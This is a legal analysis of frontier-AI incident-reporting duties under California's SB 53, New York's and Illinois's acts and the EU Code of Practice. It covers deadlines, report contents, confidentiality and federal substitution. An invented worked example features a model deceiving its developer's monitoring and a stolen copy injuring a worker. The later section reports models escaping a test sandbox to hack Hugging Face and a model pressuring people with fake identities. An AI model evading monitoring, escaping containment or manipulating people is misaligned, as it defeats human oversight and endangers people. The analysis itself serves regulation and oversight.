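Counting every calendar day is the safe way to measure California's 15 days and the Code's tiers. This matters most for the EU's two-day tier, because a developer that learns of its model's involvement on a Friday and counts only business days could miss the deadline before its office reopens.

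### Why California chose 15 days and New York 72 hours

California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident. Its predecessor, SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

The clearest explanation is in *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee, from July. The committee compared the 15 days with New York's 72 hours and asked whether an effective response needed a prompt report. It also asked whether the Attorney General, who was then due to receive the reports, was the right authority to deal with an imminent threat. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to split the duty so that developers would quickly warn the police or another suitable agency, and report to the state within 15 days. On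 this view, the state's report is mainly for learning from incidents, and it can wait until the developer has investigated.

This reasoning supports a longer deadline, but not specifically 15 days. It also became weaker when Cal OES, whose job is to respond to emergencies, replaced the Attorney General as the recipient. The committee nevertheless repeated in September that law enforcement could respond in ways that Cal OES might not.

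New York kept its 72-hour deadline despite an attempt to remove it. The legislature's 2025 bill included the deadline, but in December Governor Hochul replaced the bill's text with language almost identical to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists wanted the two laws to match, arguing that companies needed uniform state rules. Legislators got the 72-hour deadline back but gave up other provisions, including a ban on releasing unsafe models and a duty to report when a developer believes a threat is imminent.

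The sponsors presented the shorter deadline as one of several ways New York had gone further than California. Assembly Member Alex Bores told City & State that the deal proved SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". That explains why they wanted a deadline shorter than 15 days, but not why they chose three days. The only rationale in the act's findings is that timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks".

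California's regulators will usually get a fuller account of an incident than New York's, but up to 12 days later, because developers reporting to New York often will not yet know what went wrong.

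## One incident reported to four governments: a worked example

California, New York and Illinois require nearly identical reports that can each fit on one page. The EU's Code of Practice requires a much longer report, delivered in stages. A company that has to report one incident to all four governments will write most of these documents before it fully understands what happened.

### What each report must contain

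New York's act requires the same four items as Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Illinois's emergency agency must set up a reporting mechanism that includes all four items, but the clause on the developer's duty omits internal use. A developer should still say whether internal use was involved, since the question will be on the form.

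None of the three acts requires the developer to explain what caused the incident or what it is doing in response. The Code of Practice requires both. Its safety chapter, from the European Commission, lists nine items:

- the start and end dates, or the best approximations
- the resulting harm and the people affected
- the chain of events that led to the incident
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's involvement
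- what the company has done, or intends to do, in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do
- a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed
- any connected patterns from monitoring after release, such as data on near misses

The initial report must cover all nine items except the root cause analysis and the monitoring patterns, which the final report must include along with the rest. Companies report "to the best of their knowledge" and must record which facts they do not yet have. They must keep their documentation for at least five years. According to the Code's recitals, companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they hear of an incident.

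California's reporting portal is already open, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially, and developers also use it to submit their periodic summaries of risks from internal use. All three states must accept incident reports from the public, so a worried employee or an injured person could file before the developer does, and the agency could then compare the two accounts.

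### An invented incident in March 2027

The company and events are invented. The company is based in San Francisco, has revenue above $500 million and has signed the Code. It sells a frontier model in the EU and the United States, and its staff in California and New York use a more capable version that it has not released. That internal version probably counts under the Code, because the Code's glossary generally treats the versions of a model that together create a systemic risk, including the most advanced, as one model. All times are Pacific.

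- **Monday, March 1, 09:00.** An alert shows that the weights of the internal version have left the company. Nobody knows who or what copied them.
- **Tuesday, March 2, 17:00.** Staff now have facts showing that the model deceived the company's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This did not happen in a test.
- **Thursday, March 4, 12:00.** The company's incident committee formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.
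- **Monday, March 8, 10:00.** The company learns from a news story that a copy of the model has interfered with machinery at a packaging plant in Ohio and crushed a worker's hand. The copy can still reach the machinery, so other workers could die. The committee immediately determines that this is also a critical safety incident.

| Report | Time runs from | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: deception | Tuesday, March 2, 17:00 | Friday, March 5, 17:00 |
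| New York: deception | March 2, 17:00 (facts) or March 4, 12:00 (determination) | Friday, March 5, 17:00, or Sunday, March 7, 12:00; Monday, March 8, 12:00 if New York's weekend rule also applies |
| EU: initial report on the cybersecurity breach | March 1 or March 2 | Saturday, March 6, or Sunday, March 7 |
| All three states: 24-hour warning | March 8, 10:00 | Tuesday, March 9, 10:00 |
| New York and Illinois: injury | March 8, 10:00 | Thursday, March 11, 10:00 |
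| EU: serious harm to health | March 1 or March 8 | Tuesday, March 16, or Tuesday, March 23 |
| California: deception | March 2 or March 4 | Wednesday, March 17, or Friday, March 19 |
| California: injury | March 8 | Tuesday, March 23 |
| EU: intermediate report | Initial report, if filed on March 6 | Saturday, April 3 |
| EU: final report | Resolution of the incident, assumed to be April 12 | Friday, June 11 |

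The alert on March 1 starts no state deadline, because the states count a theft of weights only once it has led to death or injury. It probably starts the EU deadline, although the company could argue that on Monday it knew only that somebody had taken a file, and that the period starts on Tuesday, when staff learn what the model did. But the Code expressly includes theft of weights by outsiders, so Saturday is the safer deadline. It is also safer to file before 15:00 San Francisco time, when Saturday ends in Brussels.

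New York's range comes from its two triggers. If the earlier one sets the deadline, the report is due on Friday, which gives the company 29 hours to file after the committee meets on Thursday. A company whose committee met only on Mondays would miss the deadline.

In California, the dispute is whether the company discovered the incident when its staff had the facts or when its committee reached a conclusion. The two dates are only two days apart, and a company that has already reported to New York and Illinois gains little by waiting for the later one.

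The injury on March 8 could be a second incident, or just new information about the deception the company has already reported to New York and Illinois. If it is just new information, there is no deadline for reporting it, because all three state acts allow, but do not require, developers to amend a report when they learn more about an incident. But a second deadline is the better reading, because the theft of the weights became a critical safety incident only when it led to an injury, and the acts require developers to report "any" such incident. In New York and Illinois, the company can satisfy both readings by filing one document by March 11 that amends the first report and contains everything a new report would need. In California, a single report by March 17 can cover both the deception and the injury.

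The EU deadline is similarly unclear. If the injury is part of the breach that the company discovered on March 1, the 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health is March 16. If it is a separate incident, the deadline is March 23. The company could also argue that its initial report has already met the deadline and that the injury can wait for the intermediate report in April, but relying on this would be unwise because the Code also requires reporting without undue delay. The Code's list of harms has no territorial limit, so the company should report the injury even though it happened in Ohio.

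An attorney general might argue that the 24-hour warning period began on March 2, when the company knew that a deceptive model's weights were outside its control, and that the warning was therefore due on March 3. The argument is weak on these facts, because on March 2 nobody knew whether the copy was running. It would be much stronger if staff had already seen the copy trying to reach industrial machinery.

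If the company used the earliest date in each row, it would make about ten submissions between March 5 and March 17, counting the two Illinois offices separately. California would receive its report last of the four governments, even though the company is based there. The company could instead send Cal OES its first report on March 5 and amend it later, which would be sensible because it will already have written a report with the same four items.

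### What the company can truthfully report at each deadline

**Friday, March 5: New York and Illinois.** The company can describe the alert, the missing weights and the deception, and it can confirm that the model was in internal use. The reason the incident qualifies is the deception, because the company knows of no injury. An honest description could be very short:

> On March 1 we found that weights of a model we use internally had left our systems. On March 2 we found evidence that the model had deceived our monitoring. We do not yet know when this began, where the copy is or whether anyone is running it. We know of no injuries.

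The company noticed the missing weights on March 1, but the copying may have happened earlier. The Code allows approximate dates. The state acts just require "the date", so the company should say whether it is reporting the date of the copying or the date it was discovered.

**Saturday, March 6: the AI Office.** The company has the same facts as on Friday but must answer more questions. It can identify the model, give the sequence of events so far, list the logs it has preserved and describe its response, such as shutting down the internal version. It can report the loss of the weights as harm and say that it knows of no injuries. It should also recommend an action for the authorities, such as asking hosting companies to look for the copy. It cannot yet explain the cause, but the initial report does not require it to.

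**Tuesday, March 9: the 24-hour warning.** The acts do not specify what this warning must contain. The police in Ohio or the FBI need to know which plant is in danger, what the copy can still reach and how to contact the company's engineers. They do not need to know why the event meets a legal definition in California. The company should call as soon as it learns of the danger, rather than wait up to 24 hours while the plant runs machinery that a hostile program can reach.

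**On Thursday, March 11,** when the company reports to New York and Illinois again, it can include the injury and add the theft of the weights as a second reason the incident qualifies. It might also cite loss of control, since a copy the company cannot stop has injured someone. It should not claim that the copy chose to attack the plant if a person might have been directing the copy.

**March 16 and 17: the AI Office and California.** Suppose that on March 15, after two weeks of investigation, the company finds that the first transfer of weights took place on February 24, five days before the alert. Both reports can include this finding.

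The April 3 intermediate report to the AI Office updates the earlier answers. The June 11 final report must give the root cause. Suppose in May the investigators find that an employee saw a warning about the transfer on February 24 and dismissed it as a false alarm. The final report has to include this, because the root cause analysis covers failures of the company's safeguards.

### Reports that contradict each other

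If the company never amends its first state reports, the governments will hold different accounts of the same incident:

| | New York and Illinois, March 5 | California, March 17 | EU, June 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Discovered March 1; start unknown | Began February 24 | Began February 24 |
| Injuries | None known | One | One |
| Cause | Unknown | Under investigation | Includes a warning that an employee dismissed |

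None of these accounts was false when the company gave it. But an official who saw only the first and last columns might suspect that the company had hidden the injury and the dismissed warning.

The company can prevent this by amending all its state reports whenever it files an update with the AI Office. The state acts do not limit the number of amendments or set a deadline for them. Each amendment should identify the statement it corrects and the date the company learned the new fact. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or changed its story.

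The dismissed warning may also have started the Illinois deadline earlier. If the employee already had facts that supported a reasonable belief on February 24, the Illinois report was due on February 27, before the company's managers knew that anything was wrong. One ambiguous warning about a file transfer probably would not be enough, because the reportable event was the model's deception. Still, the root cause analysis that the company writes for the EU could become evidence that its Illinois report was late. Although the company has a strong reason to write that analysis clearly, this risk gives it an equally strong incentive to be vague.

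### False and misleading statements

The New York State Senate text of the state's act bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Illinois and California have the same bans. All three states exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

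The company should assume that the bans apply to its confidential incident reports. A developer might argue that they do not, because they appear in the sections on published safety documents, but their wording has no such limit. In this example, the first state reports must explain why the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and that explanation is plainly a statement about catastrophic risk.

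The exception covers a statement only if it is reasonable as well as made in good faith. On March 5, the company can reasonably say "We know of no injuries" if it has looked for them. Saying "Nobody is in danger" would be unreasonable because the company doesn't know where the copy is, and the exception would not apply even if an executive sincerely believed it.

The exception seems to judge a statement by what the developer knew when making it. On that reading, an honest mistake on March 5 does not become a violation when the company learns the truth on March 15, but the exception would not cover repeating the mistake in California on March 17. The acts make amendments optional, so failing to amend the earlier reports probably does not break the ban by itself, but an attorney general could use it as evidence that the original statement was not made in good faith.

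In New York and Illinois, a large developer faces the same maximum fines for violating the ban as for failing to report. A company that is unsure of its facts is therefore safer filing an incomplete report that admits its gaps than filing late or guessing.

The state acts have no equivalent of the EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But New York's preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so the company could report the crushed hand and still blame whoever was running the copy.

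### Public records and onward sharing

Members of the public cannot get the state reports through records requests, because all three acts exempt the reports from the state's public-records law. New York's exemption also expressly covers any report that the DFS office passes to another government body. In the EU, the Code provides that the AI Office will apply the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what it receives.

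These exemptions have gaps. Each covers reports that a developer submits to the state's designated offices. In the example, the 24-hour warning goes to the police in Ohio or to the FBI, so Ohio or federal law would determine whether a journalist could obtain it. Federal law would also govern any copy that a state sends to a federal agency. The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but an employee who reports the incident to the Attorney General cannot be sure that it would.

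California must send the legislature and governor an annual summary, but passing on individual reports is optional. CalMatters (2025) overstated the duty when it wrote that the state will share the reports, possibly redacted, with legislators and the governor.

The three states have different powers to share reports:

| State | Who may pass reports on | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES or the Attorney General | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
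| New York | DFS office | "Other governmental entities" |
| Illinois | The emergency agency or the Attorney General | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |

California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they share a report. New York "may" consider those risks, and its office can also weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

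New York's wording is broad enough for its office to send a report to California, Illinois or perhaps the European Commission. Whether California or Illinois can send one to New York is less clear, because "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means the state's own. California could therefore learn about the incident from New York on March 5, but New York might never see California's fuller account.

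The federal government is the only outside body with which all three state laws clearly allow the states to share reports. A federal agency could therefore receive all three states' versions of the incident, even though no federal law requires the company to report it. The agency would be well placed to notice contradictions between them. But no state has to share anything with it, and it would not automatically receive the EU's root cause analysis.

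### What companies have reported so far

No company or state agency appears to have publicly confirmed a critical safety incident report under SB 53. The reports are confidential, so some may have been filed. Reports in the EU are also hard to see from outside, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of some safety documents but not their incident reports.

The best-known incident of 2026 did not have to be reported in California. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with their cyber safeguards switched off. The models were apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated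 actions and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED gives two reasons: SB 53 covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is doubtful because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. KQED's summary also omits SB 53's deception category. The more convincing explanation is that nobody was hurt, the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, and public accounts describe models that broke out of a test, not models that deceived OpenAI about what they were doing. If evidence of such deception emerged, the state's conclusion would be open to question.

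The EU result would probably be different, because the Code covers cyberattacks even when nobody is hurt. If one of the models involved was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI's five days to report would have started when it traced the attack to its own test, not when Hugging Face detected it. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account does not name them.

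Other companies have disclosed incidents too. A news article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing contractor's configuration error. It also reports that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. These public disclosures do not show that anyone filed a report with a state or the EU.

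In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. It cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly concluded that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has also said that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). These are proposals, so the March 2027 example uses the law as it stands.

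The first official evidence about filings should come from Cal OES, which must send the legislature and governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on January 1, 2027. California's online tracker, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026, months before the deadline. Cal OES posts such documents on its page *Reports to the Legislature*. A summary with no incidents would mean that none of the escapes the governor's office cited had led to a report that Cal OES reviewed.

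New York's annual summaries begin on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029. The invented incident could therefore appear in California's and New York's summaries about ten months after it happened, and in Illinois's nearly two years after. Removing the company's name may not hide its identity, because few companies train frontier models and a summary that mentioned one theft of weights and one crushed hand would be easy to match with the news story from Ohio.

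## How California can accept compliance with a federal rule instead

SB 53 lets developers skip the report to Cal OES if they follow a federal reporting rule that Cal OES has designated as a substitute. Subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the same section that creates the reporting duty, set out how this works. Cal OES does not appear to have designated any rule yet. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the state's reporting portal, lists no federal substitute.

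### What Cal OES may designate

Under subdivision (h), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, Cal OES "may adopt regulations" designating federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. A document must pass two tests:

- It sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

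The word "may" leaves the choice to Cal OES. Even if Congress copied California's reporting duty word for word, Cal OES would not have to designate the federal law. Until it did, developers would have to report to both governments.

The act requires Cal OES to designate a document by regulation, so a letter or press release isn't enough. California's Office of Administrative Law reviews state agencies' regulations before they take effect, which makes designation slow. It is also easy to anticipate, because the office's *Proposed Regulations Under Review* lists pending regulations and is updated daily.

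Only federal documents qualify. Reporting to the EU's AI Office or complying with a private technical standard does not count. Cal OES cannot change this by regulation, because the act gives it no power to designate other kinds of document. However, a federal agency could copy a private standard into its own guidance, and Cal OES could then designate that guidance if it passed both tests.

A federal rule passes the purpose test only if its drafters meant it to address frontier models, because "catastrophic risk" covers only disasters involving a frontier model. A general rule on workplace injuries would therefore fail, even if it required faster and fuller reports than California does.

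Subdivision (h) also specifies that the federal document need not require reports to California. Cal OES could therefore designate a rule under which it never sees a report, and its annual summary would omit incidents reported only to the federal government. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policies. California would have much less of that evidence if the largest developers all used a federal substitute.

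### What happens when a developer opts in

A designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the federal document. From then on, the law treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates California law. This treatment lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

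The substitution covers only the duties in section 22757.13. According to the California Legislature's text, section 22757.12 contains the requirements for the safety framework and transparency reports, the ban on misleading statements, and the duty to send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. A large developer that reported all its incidents to the federal government would still have to send Cal OES those summaries.

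The 24-hour warning requirement is in section 22757.13, so a federal document could replace it too. If the designated document has no rule on imminent danger, the better reading is that the warning duty remains, because a developer can't meet a standard that the document does not contain. A developer might argue that meeting the whole federal document counts as complying with the whole California section, but that reading would allow a company not to tell the police about a threat to someone's life.

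Subdivision (h) covers documents that only state standards as well as those that impose requirements, so voluntary federal guidance can become binding on a developer that opts in. For example, a federal agency might publish voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If Cal OES designates the guidance and a developer opts in, missing that deadline violates SB 53, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer. A developer that follows the guidance without opting in does not take on this risk.

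The fine may not cover every violation of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes penalties for large developers that fail to report an incident, fail to publish or transmit a required document, or break their own safety framework. If the federal guidance also called for developers to keep their logs for two years, a developer that had opted in and deleted its logs sooner would violate SB 53, but the deletion would be hard to fit into any of those categories.

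California might not find out about violations, because the missing report never had to be filed with the state. It might have to rely on a federal agency or an employee to tell it. The act's whistleblower rules would help, because they protect certain safety employees who tell the Attorney General about violations of the act, and failing to meet a designated federal standard is a violation.

The act does not specify when a developer must opt in. If a developer reports an incident to a federal agency after 60 hours but forgets about Cal OES until day 14, it can apparently comply with California's law by opting in that day, without filing anything else. Withdrawing late is less useful, because a developer that missed the federal deadline while opted in has already violated SB 53. A prompt report to Cal OES might still make the Attorney General less inclined to sue.

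### What opting in would change in the March 2027 example

Suppose Cal OES had designated that 72-hour guidance before the invented incident in March 2027, and the company had opted in. If the federal 72 hours started at the same time as Illinois's, the company's federal report on the deception would be due with its Illinois report, at 17:00 on Friday, March 5. If it filed the federal report on Saturday, it would violate California law even though California's own deadline, March 17, was still 11 days away.

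Opting in would not reduce the number of reports. The company would send a federal agency the reports it would otherwise have sent to Cal OES. It would still have to report to the EU, and to New York and Illinois unless those states had designated the guidance under their own substitution clauses.

Opting in saves a company work only if it is going to report to the federal agency anyway. Even then, it saves only a form that can fit on one page, and the company risks a California fine if it misses a federal deadline. Many companies would probably do better to file both reports. The best reason to opt in may be that the company files one fewer account of the incident that could contradict the others.

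### The meaning of "substantially equivalent"

SB 53 does not define this phrase. Two documents from the time of its passage describe a stricter test, without the word "substantially". The committee's September 2025 analysis refers to federal rules that are "equivalent or stricter", and *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) refers to federal standards that "maintain or exceed" the act's protections. The enacted text takes priority over both, and "substantially" would have no effect there if it did not allow some shortfall.

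The table gives examples of differences that Cal OES could probably accept and ones that it probably could not.

| Dimension | California's rule | Probably close enough | Probably too different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Four categories | The same events under other names | No duty to report deception |
| Speed | 15 days from discovery, plus a 24-hour warning of imminent danger | 18 days from discovery, plus the same warning | 60 days |
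| Contents | Date, reasons, description, internal use | No question about internal use | A yearly count of incidents |
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Only the victims of an attack |

The **events covered** should matter most when California decides whether to accept a federal rule. A rule based on injuries and damage would miss deception by AI models, and reports of deception are the state's only early warning. A federal rule could also be stricter than California's by covering more events, such as this summer's escapes from test environments. None of those escapes triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the act's author, called this gap a mistake.

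If California's legislature closes the gap, a federal document that matched the old definition could become too narrow. Cal OES would then have to revoke the document's designation, even though the document itself had not changed.

**Speed** depends on when the reporting period starts as well as how long it is. A period of 72 hours from reasonable belief that an incident occurred is stricter than California's because it is shorter and starts earlier. If a 15-day period starts only when an internal investigation ends, it is as long as California's, but the report could be due months later.

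The required contents are so basic that almost any serious federal form would include most of them. The question about internal use is the most likely to be missing. That would be a real loss, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about models that a company has not released. Still, the gap is probably too small to disqualify a document.

**Who must report** should matter least, as long as the duty falls on developers. A federal rule that covered only the biggest companies would not leave a gap, because developers opt in one at a time and smaller ones would keep reporting to Cal OES. The test also compares standards "for critical safety incident reporting", which more naturally describes what companies report, and how fast, than which companies must report. A strict reader could still argue that a narrower rule is looser, since California's duty binds every frontier developer.

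### Federal rules that are stricter in one way and looser in another

Suppose one federal rule sets a 72-hour deadline but does not cover deception, and another covers all four categories plus near misses but allows 25 days. The act does not settle whether Cal OES should compare each rule with California's requirements as a whole or item by item. "Substantially" suggests an overall comparison, but "stricter than" fits an item-by-item comparison better, since a rule that is looser in an important respect is hard to call stricter overall.

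A sensible test is whether the rule's strength makes up for its weakness. The 25-day rule might pass, because the government would get more information than California requires, although later. The 72-hour rule should fail, because faster reports on other incidents would not reveal a deception that nobody has to report.

A federal rule that covers only one of the four categories does not qualify, because the document must be substantially equivalent to what the California section requires. The words "to the extent" give some support to accepting such a rule for part of the duty, so that a developer could report weight thefts under a federal cybersecurity rule and everything else to Cal OES. But the equivalence requirement would still apply. Cal OES may designate "one or more" documents, so it could perhaps combine several narrow rules that together cover all four categories, though that would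 be a bold use of the clause.

### Three federal candidates

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to a general federal duty to report cyber incidents. It will apply to covered organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. They will have to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing a qualifying incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom.

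The duty has not started, because CISA has not issued its final rule. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finalizing it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

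The final text is not public, so the rule's scope could still change. Companies have asked CISA to align the rule with existing federal, state and international reporting duties, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning them (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

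Harmonization is unlikely to make CIRCIA a substitute for SB 53. CIRCIA has a stricter deadline than SB 53 but covers only cyber incidents. SB 53 covers events that may not be cyber incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer or injuring a worker after the developer loses control of it.

CIRCIA also puts the duty on the wrong company, because it requires reports from the covered organization that experiences an incident. If a frontier model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital may have to report to CISA, but the model's developer does not. The developer would have to report the theft of its own weights if the final rule covers AI laboratories.

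Even if the events matched perfectly, the federal rule would still have to pass the purpose test. Congress passed CIRCIA to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks of every kind, months before ChatGPT was released. Cal OES could argue that the reports would help detect attacks by frontier models, but that would be a useful side effect of CIRCIA rather than its intended purpose.

The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). This framework comes much closer to passing the purpose test, assuming the government wants early access to look for dangerous capabilities. Being voluntary doesn't disqualify it, since guidance documents can qualify.

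But testing a model before release is different from reporting what it does afterwards. Unless the framework also contains a standard for reporting incidents, Cal OES has nothing to compare with California's standard. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the administration was refusing to release details in early November ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework," The Information, November 2026). It would also be very hard for Cal OES to base a public regulation on an unpublished document.

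The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI has committed to working with CAISI on evaluations of capabilities that affect national security, according to Lehane's letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025).

An agreement between an agency and one company is not a law or a regulation, and it is hardly a guidance document. Like the framework, it appears to be mainly about testing. It could include a promise to report incidents, but it would still be the wrong kind of document.

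CAISI could solve this by publishing guidance on incident reporting that any developer could follow. The guidance would not need to be binding and could contain just California's four categories, a deadline of 15 days or less, the 24-hour warning, the four items a report must contain and an address to send it to. This is probably the easiest route to a designation, because it needs neither an act of Congress nor a binding federal regulation.

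### Where the clause came from

In August 2025, about seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI asked California for a much broader policy. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, from chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, recommended that the state treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The version on OpenAI's website names CAISI as an example of such an agency.

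Lehane argued that California should avoid duplicating other governments' rules, and that national bodies can run tests that a state can't, such as those requiring classified expertise or sensitive information. The point about national bodies is reasonable for testing but much weaker for incident reports, because a state office doesn't need a security clearance to receive a one-page form. Some incidents may, however, involve secrets that should not be on the form.

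The clause that passed is narrower than OpenAI requested. It excludes the EU Code and applies only to incident reports. It also requires a developer to meet the federal standard, whereas OpenAI had proposed that a signature should be enough. The Code might have failed the equivalence test anyway, because it generally does not cover deception that causes no harm.

It is unclear whether the letter influenced the clause. The timing suggests it may have, but others also wanted federal rules. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". The clause was in the bill by the September 5 version. Its present form dates from no earlier than the decision to send incident reports to Cal OES, and in the committee's July analysis they still went to the Attorney General. In September, the committee said the clause might "lay the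 framework for a national standard" for reporting such events.

Newsom's signing message is the clearest official explanation of the clause's purpose. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state would need to align its rules to spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements. He called the clause a "compliance pathway" for incident reports and encouraged the legislature to watch for federal action and align the rest of the act if necessary. This fits the text of the act, under which only the legislature, not Cal OES, could accept a federal substitute for safety frameworks or transparency reports.

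*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the clause a "novel mechanism for federal deference" and a possible template for coordinating state and federal oversight. State data-breach laws have used similar clauses for years, though the mechanism may be new in AI law.

### Similar clauses in cyber and data-breach law

CIRCIA has its own exception for duplicate reports. A company does not have to report to CISA if another rule or contract already requires it to send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a substantially similar timeline. The exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a system for sharing the reports.

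CISA gives up a company's report only when it can get the information from another agency. The biggest difference is that California's clause has no such condition, so Cal OES can give up the report and receive nothing. But California's clause is stricter in one respect, because a developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

CIRCIA's exception covers only reports to other federal agencies, so a report to Cal OES would not replace a report to CISA. If CIRCIA's final rule covers AI laboratories, a developer whose model weights are stolen and used to injure someone could have to report to both agencies.

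State data-breach laws, which require companies to tell people when hackers steal their personal information, usually make it simpler to comply with a federal rule instead. Pennsylvania's law treats a company as compliant if it follows the notification rules of its main federal regulator. The company does not have to declare anything, and no state agency has to compare the two sets of rules first, because the legislature decided in advance to accept a whole class of federal rules.

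California's data-breach law has a narrower exception. It treats health care organizations as meeting its rules on the contents of a notice if they have "complied completely" with the matching federal rules. The rest of the state law, including its deadline, still applies to them.

SB 53 could not easily have followed either model, because no federal reporting rule for AI incidents existed to be named. The legislature instead wrote a test for future federal rules and left Cal OES to apply it. This makes the clause flexible, but a developer can't rely on a new federal rule until Cal OES acts.

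### Could Washington weaken California's standard?

A federal agency can change a document after Cal OES has designated it. Suppose Cal OES designates guidance with a 10-day deadline, and a later administration extends the deadline to 60 days. A developer that had opted in could report on day 59 and argue that it still complied with California law. The federal government would in effect have extended California's deadline without a vote by the state legislature.

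Subdivision (j) addresses this objection. Although Cal OES can choose whether to designate a document, it "shall revoke" the designation if the document no longer passes the tests in subdivision (h). The federal government therefore cannot permanently lower California's standard, and it cannot lower it at all unless Cal OES has designated a document and developers have opted in.

This protects California less well in the short term. The act sets no deadline for revoking a designation and does not require Cal OES to check whether federal documents have changed. Developers can keep relying on a designated federal document until Cal OES repeals the regulation designating it, which can take months. If a federal deadline grew gradually, from 15 days to 18 and then to 22, Cal OES might never see an obvious moment to revoke.

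Cal OES could close much of this gap by designating a specific dated version of a document. A developer that followed a later, weaker version would then no longer meet the designated standard. If the federal agency stopped accepting reports under the old version, the developer would have to go back to reporting to Cal OES.

A dated designation would not help if the federal agency stopped enforcing the rule without changing its text. The tests in subdivision (h) concern a document's requirements and purpose, so Cal OES would probably not have to revoke the designation over a lack of enforcement. California could still enforce the standard itself against developers that had opted in, but it would need to know that they had failed to report. Cal OES could address this by designating only documents whose federal agency had agreed to share its reports with California. Subdivision (h) does not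 require such an agreement, but Cal OES can insist on one because designation is optional.

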